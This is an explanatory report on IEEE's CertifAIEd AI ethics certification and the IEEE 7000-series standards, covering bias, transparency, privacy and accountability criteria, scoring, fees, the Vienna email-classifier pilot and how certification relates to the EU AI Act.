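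A deliberate correction might be necessary when a tool that ranks job applicants is trained on past hires. If the employer used to reject people with career breaks, the tool will learn to mark them down, and women may lose more points than men. To remove this unfair disadvantage, the developers could reduce the weight given to career breaks, even though that would favour some applicants compared with the original model.

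Under IEEE 7003, the team records such decisions in a **bias profile**. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes this as a repository for everything the organisation has considered about bias, from the initial design until it takes the system out of service. IEEE names three further elements, which would apply to the ranking tool as follows:

- **Criteria for choosing validation data.** The team needs test data suitable for detecting bias. A set of CVs consisting mostly of men's wouldn't show how the tool treats women.
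- **Application boundaries.** The company works out, and tells its customers, what it has designed and validated the tool to do. If it tested the tool on sales jobs, a hospital should know not to rank nurses with it.
- **User expectations.** Recruiters should understand that a score can reflect a correlation without a cause. Past hires may often have played team sports, but that doesn't mean the sport made them good at the job.

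In IEEE 7003 a "bias profile" is a record, but CertifAIEd uses the term for the pattern of bias in a system's behaviour. CertifAIEd applicants have to show that they have "maintained" the same bias profile in each setting where they use the system, and that they haven't hidden anything that might affect it. The shared term is therefore weaker evidence of a common design than it looks, and a company can't satisfy the CertifAIEd requirement by handing over its IEEE 7003 file unless the file includes measurements from the running system.

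The suite has detailed rules on **protected characteristics**. If the ranking tool uses applicants' sex, even to correct an unfair disadvantage, the company must identify that characteristic, explain the purpose, show that it explored alternatives and describe what would probably happen if the tool didn't use it. The company must also show that it complies with the law, which may forbid using sex at all. Removing sex from the data wouldn't end the company's duties, because career breaks and other details can act as proxies for it.

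For **new contexts**, CertifAIEd requires more than a warning about application boundaries. If the company moves a system to a new setting, it must adapt the system and repeat all its tests. It must also provide channels for feedback in local languages. Under IEEE 7003 the hospital would know that nobody had validated the tool for nurses, while under CertifAIEd the company would have to tune and test it on local data before the hospital used it. The hospital, as the operator, also has duties.

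CertifAIEd also requires monitoring throughout a system's life, since some bias appears only after people start using the system. The company must specify in advance what will trigger an intervention and who will carry it out. It must also compare performance before and after the intervention to show that the correction worked. Its contracts must identify who is accountable if the monitoring fails.

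Neither IEEE's descriptions of IEEE 7003 nor CertifAIEd's public criteria contain a numerical fairness threshold. The CertifAIEd applicant chooses and justifies its own thresholds, including the trigger for intervention. Suppose the tool shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The women's rate is 0.7 times the men's (0.21 / 0.30). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But a company that set its trigger at 0.65 would not have to intervene under its own plan if the assessor had accepted its reasons.

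A good argument for leaving out a number is that fairness has several measures, and a change that equalises shortlisting rates can make error rates less equal. CertifAIEd's notes acknowledge that designers have to balance such aims. A fixed ratio would also make little sense for a medical system that should treat men and women differently. But certificates are harder to compare without a fixed number, because two certified ranking tools could allow very different gaps. An employer choosing between them should ask each seller for its measure, its threshold and the justification.

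### Accountability: a suite without a standard

CertifAIEd's fourth suite, on accountability, covers who answers for a system and what they do when it goes wrong. It has no direct counterpart among the four standards because none of them has accountability as its subject.

The suite is unusually specific about tools like the one in this example. IEEE says the amount of human review should be proportionate. A chip in a fire alarm needs review only at design and manufacture, with product liability covering later faults, but decision-making in human resources needs it throughout the system's life. The company must also build in explanation tools from the design phase so that the people overseeing the system can understand it. This partly makes up for the lack of an explanation function in the transparency suite, although the explanations are not necessarily for applicants.

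A recruiter who invites the top ten applicants without reading any CVs provides little oversight. The privacy suite addresses this more clearly by requiring evidence that human overseers have real decision-making power. The accountability suite uses "rubber stamping" in a different sense, to describe a company that goes through the motions of ethics to look good. To show that it isn't doing so, the company can produce minutes of board meetings on ethics and a register of ethical issues, and name the person responsible for its ethics policy. Minutes are easy to produce, so this evidence is weaker than what the suite requires on errors, where the company must measure how many incidents occur, how well it deals with them and how quickly it can carry out an emergency response, such as a "red button" procedure.

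Parts of the standards can supply evidence for the suite. In the IEEE 7001 draft, the upper levels for lawyers and expert witnesses involve ethical governance and audit trails. An IEEE 7000 project also records who approved its value priorities. The company would still have to collect its incident records and emergency procedures separately.

| Subject | Standard | Main content of the standard | Main content of the CertifAIEd suite |
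|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | IEEE 7001 | A separate grade for each of five audiences, with explanations and logged reasons at higher levels | Disclosure of AI, opt-out, challenges, logs, governance and no hiding behind trade secrets |
| Privacy | IEEE 7002 | An engineering process for personal data, with privacy impact assessments and checklists | Openness about inferences and government access, human oversight, security and deletion |
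| Bias | IEEE 7003 | A bias profile as a record, validation data, application boundaries and user expectations | Justified use of protected characteristics, retesting in new contexts, monitoring and intervention triggers |
| Accountability | None of the four | No direct counterpart | Human review, error handling, emergency response and records of who is responsible |

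## What a certificate shows, and what conformity with a standard shows

A CertifAIEd product certificate shows that an independent certifier accepted the applicant's evidence for a particular selection of criteria. An organisation can claim conformity with one of the IEEE 7000 standards without any independent check. The certificate is often stronger evidence than such a claim, but its value depends on which criteria applied and how high the pass mark was.

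### From enquiry to certificate

IEEE divides the certification of a product into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | The applicant describes the product and how it operates | The applicant and an IEEE Authorized Assessor agree the scope |
| Ethical profiling | They consider which human values the product affects, and how much | Both agree on the values and impacts, which determine the risk profile and the criteria suites |
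| Assessment | The applicant collects evidence and writes the Case for Ethics | The assessor supplies the criteria and comments on the evidence, and the applicant chooses what to submit |
| Certification | An IEEE Authorized Certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and related material | The certifier |

Ethical profiling has the most influence on how demanding the assessment will be. For each of 26 values, including dignity, trust and fairness, the participants identify concrete situations in which the product could support or undermine it, then rate the likelihood and severity of the effects. According to IEEE, higher-risk systems are typically assessed against several criteria suites, while a lower-risk system might be assessed against fewer. An applicant therefore benefits from a low rating and takes part in the discussion that produces it.

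The assessor is a check on this, but also helps the applicant understand the requirements and improve the evidence. This help is useful to an honest company without ethics specialists, but it means that the independence of the result depends mainly on the certifier.

IEEE describes the certifier's task as reviewing documents and doesn't mention running the product. The applicant produces these documents, which can include test results and system logs. A certifier can easily notice that a complaints procedure is missing, but would find it harder to notice that a company ran ten bias tests and submitted only the best three.

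### What the score means

Most requirements get a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means the product does not meet the requirement, 2 means it needs improvement, 3 means it meets the baseline, 4 means it "sustains" the baseline and 5 means it exceeds it. The usual pass mark is 3, though IEEE allows a higher one where the risk is particularly high. The top-level finding is either that there are no critical findings or that some areas need attention.

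The score aggregates how well the product satisfies more detailed goals, but the public specifications don't give a formula. If it were a simple average, a product that scored 5, 4, 2 and 1 on four goals would get 12 / 4 = 3 and pass, despite falling short on two of them. The top-level finding should reveal this if one of the shortfalls is critical.

Some requirements use other scales. For moving a system to a new context, the scale in IEEE's bias suite is 0 for nonconformance, 1 for partial conformance and 2 for conformance, with no pass mark listed beside these scores.

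The programme has described a certified product as 100 percent in conformance. This is defensible if it means that the product reached the pass mark on every criterion that applied to it, but it does not mean a perfect score or conformity with all four suites. A buyer will learn more from the certifier's report on each criterion, which may also suggest improvements, than from the certification mark.

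Which requirements apply also depends on the system's impact level. The public transparency requirements apply from low impact upwards, while the bias and accountability requirements apply only at high impact. The privacy requirements on governance, operations and design apply at medium or high impact in the specification from IEEE (2022). Read literally, these levels would exempt a low-impact chatbot from the public requirements on accountability and bias. This inference rests on Level 1 alone, and the best-documented certification suggests that it is wrong.

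### The City of Vienna's email classifier

The pilot for CertifAIEd involved a system that sorts customers' emails at Wien Energie, an energy supplier owned by Wiener Stadtwerke. IEEE reports that customer service received more than 1,000 emails a day. An employee had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which took just under 30 seconds per email and filled one person's working day. Wiener Stadtwerke trained its system on several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted.

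After the system sorts the emails, a human reads each one and decides what to do and how to reply. The most likely harm from a wrong category is therefore a delay.

A panel of five IEEE experts rated how likely the system was to undermine each of the 26 values. They classed the system as low-risk and found accountability to be the most relevant suite. IEEE SA then gave the company 43 criteria from that suite.

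The public accountability specification has only 16 requirements, all labelled high impact, yet a low-risk system faced 43. If IEEE counted criteria in the same way in both places, at least 27 of them came from the unpublished Level 2. A low-impact product can evidently face substantial unpublished requirements, so the public bias table doesn't establish that such a product is exempt from the bias suite.

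Slides from Wiener Stadtwerke, published by Digital Austria (2022), show some of these detailed criteria, including hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings that control how a model learns), reducing false alarms, and avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". The first two have no counterpart in the public accountability requirements. The company's Case for Ethics was about 150 pages long, and its evidence included system architecture, screenshots, strategy papers, minutes of meetings and data analysis results.

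The system passed, and in November 2021 IEEE announced that Vienna had earned the certification mark. The certificate covered one email classifier at a city-owned company, assessed for accountability, so IEEE's description of Vienna as the first city in the world to earn the mark makes the achievement sound broader than it was. The certificate isn't evidence about other AI systems in Vienna, and it doesn't show that the classifier met the criteria for privacy or bias.

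The pilot is also an easy case, because the system had a narrow task, plenty of good training data and a human who read every message. It shows that a company can complete the procedure, but provides little evidence of how well the procedure would detect problems in a system like the tool for ranking job applicants.

### Assessed products and certified people

In 2026 IEEE SA also offered a cheaper label, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A licensed lead assessor reviews the product using the programme's criteria and submits the result to a registry of assessed products. IEEE describes this as a "basic review" and a bridge between an unaudited product and a certified one, but says it doesn't meet the requirements for certification.

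The steps for listing a product as assessed do not include a review by an independent certifier. A buyer could easily miss this difference from certification, since both labels carry the CertifAIEd name. The buyer can tell which label applies by checking whether the product is in the registry of certified products or the registry of assessed ones.

IEEE also certifies individuals. Applicants need at least a year of professional experience with AI, and must take a course and pass an exam. The certification lasts three years and shows that the holder knows the method. It does not certify the products of the holder's employer.

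| Credential | What it covers | Fee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product certification | A product, against the applicable criteria | Depends on size and scope |
| "Assessed with" listing | A basic review of a product by a licensed assessor | $499 a year for the company |
| Upgrade from a listing to certification | The same product, after full certification | $2,999 once, less the listing fee |
| Assessment licence | The right of a lead assessor to submit reviews | $999 a year for new lead assessors |
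| Professional certification | A person's knowledge of the method | $499 for IEEE members or $649 for others, plus a preparation course |

The self-study course costs $699 for members and $799 for non-members, so the cheapest route to professional certification costs $1,198 for members and $1,448 for non-members. IEEE publishes no standard price for product certification.

IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries when it announced the Joint Specification in 2024. By July 2026, its list of assessors and lead assessors had about 305 names. The separate registry of certified professionals has about 240 names. Many people appear in both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

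The requirements for assessors have also changed. In a 2023 brochure, IEEE required candidates to pass an exam, submit a "Case for Competence" and attend an interview with a review panel. Candidates for an assessment licence now take the professional course and then a master-level course, each with an exam.

These numbers show how many people IEEE has trained, not how many products have passed. IEEE lists those products in its product registry. A programme can train hundreds of assessors and certify very few products, particularly if people take the course for their own careers.

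### Claiming conformity with a standard

Any organisation can declare that it conforms to IEEE 7000, 7001, 7002 or 7003 without an IEEE assessor or anyone else checking the claim first. A customer can demand evidence, such as the Value Register for IEEE 7000 or the System Transparency Assessment for IEEE 7001, and can make conformity a condition of the contract. An outside auditor can also examine the claim.

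An auditor, a journalist or a competitor can obtain the full text of a standard and check a claim of conformity against it. For a CertifAIEd certificate, someone independent has checked the evidence, but most outsiders can't read the detailed criteria. An expert may therefore learn more from a self-declaration that comes with its evidence than from a certificate whose report stays private. The certificate is more useful to a buyer who lacks the time or expertise to examine either.

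The original plan for at least one of the standards, IEEE 7003 on bias, included certification. StandICT.eu's *IEEE* entry gives an early description of the project, in which "certification under this standard" would let developers show users and regulators that they had followed best practice. This is evidence of what the working group intended, but it doesn't establish that a certification scheme for IEEE 7003 exists. IEEE's advice to CertifAIEd applicants recommends the 7000 series as preparation but doesn't make conformity with it a condition of the certificate.

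IEEE SA does certify against a standard in another field. IEEE 2621 covers the security of wireless diabetes devices, and in June 2024 IEEE (2024) announced the first test facilities and products recognised under a programme based on it. The security company atsec had completed two pilot projects testing medical devices against the standard. Several devices from Ascensia, which makes blood glucose monitors, then passed testing and certification and entered a public registry. A hospital can read IEEE 2621 to learn what the certificate means.

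A similar programme would be easiest to build for IEEE 7001, since an assessor can check whether a system keeps a time-stamped log or answers a "why" question. Building one for IEEE 7000 would be harder. An auditor could confirm that a team consulted stakeholders and ranked its values, but a certificate based on those checks would not show whether the finished system was ethical.

### Process and outcome

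*AI Watch: Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares IEEE's work with the planned AI Act. It reviews eight documents, including three early versions of CertifAIEd's criteria, and contrasts standards that describe a process with the certification's more outcome-based criteria. The Centre worked from drafts before the Act was final, so the report's ratings can't be applied to the published standards or the law in force.

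The contrast is only partly right. CertifAIEd requires some things that a user would notice, such as a way to opt out or to challenge a decision. But in IEEE's accountability specification, five of the eight headings deal with governance, operating documents, ethics policies or records, and the evidence for them is largely organisation charts, manuals, annual reports and minutes. Even where the public text requires incidents to be measured, it sets no maximum for them.

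IEEE says on its European product page that the certification assesses "ethics governance" during design and implementation, which is a more accurate description than "outcome-based". Vienna's criteria on tuning and false alarms suggest that the unpublished levels are more technical, but tuning a model is still an action by the developer and doesn't guarantee a particular result.

The label "process" suits IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7002 but not IEEE 7001, which grades what a system can show to each audience. For explanations, IEEE 7001 is more outcome-based than CertifAIEd's public transparency criteria.

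### What either one is worth under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard has a **presumption of conformity**, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) adopts at the European Commission's request and that the EU cites in its Official Journal. The Commission can also adopt its own common specifications, which have the same effect.

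IEEE is not one of the three bodies, so its approval of a standard does not create the presumption, and neither does IEEE 7000's status as an international standard. The presumption would arise only if a European body adopted the text and the EU cited it. CertifAIEd's criteria are not a standard, so a certificate does not create the presumption either. A certificate also does not replace an assessment by a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to check products) where the Act requires one.

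IEEE makes a modest claim when it says that the certification "aligns with" emerging requirements, including the AI Act. It is less careful on its product certification page, where it refers to demonstrating "compliance with regulatory mandates". A company that relied on that phrase could be badly mistaken about whether it complies with the law. The evidence it collected for certification, such as logs, test records and plans for human oversight, could still save it work when it prepares its legal documentation.

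A deeper objection applies to harmonised standards as much as to IEEE's. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell argue that technical standards can't certify respect for fundamental rights. The tool that ranks job applicants shows why this is plausible. A standard can require the company to measure how often the tool shortlists women and men. Whether a difference is lawful depends on the job, the employer's reasons and the alternatives, which a court may have to weigh for a particular applicant. A certifier can't settle that in advance for every employer who buys the tool.

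Standards can secure what people need to defend their rights. A job applicant who suspects discrimination needs notice that a tool ranked her, a way to challenge the result, and records a court can examine. A certifier can check for all three beforehand. Standards can also expose obvious failures, such as a company never testing its hiring tool on women's CVs.

This reply successfully defends certification, but it concedes Gornet and Maxwell's main point. A certificate can show that a company has made violations easier to detect and correct, but not that the system respects everyone's rights, which a mark for "AI ethics" encourages people to believe.

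### A certification specification on its way to becoming a standard

The Joint Specification V1.0, which IEEE SA developed with its French and German partners, could bring the certification and the standards closer together. According to IEEE, it grades six subjects separately: human control and oversight, robust and safe engineering, data protection and management, openness, fair treatment of different groups, and effects on society and the environment. Unlike CertifAIEd, it has separate headings for robustness and the environment but none for accountability, the only suite that Vienna's classifier had to meet. Parts of accountability could come under human oversight.

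The specification gives grades instead of a pass or fail. If the planned "AI Trust label" included these grades, a buyer could see that a product was strong on privacy but weak on transparency, which a single certification mark does not show. MISSION KI, a German national AI initiative, has already used the specification in developing its own quality and testing standards.

The partners also contributed the specification to IEEE's P8000 working group, which is to turn it into a standard. Approval would require the ballot that CertifAIEd's criteria never went through. The published standard would give buyers a text to hold certified products to, as IEEE 2621 does for diabetes devices. Its usefulness to them would depend on whether it included the detailed requirements or left them in licensed documents, as CertifAIEd does.
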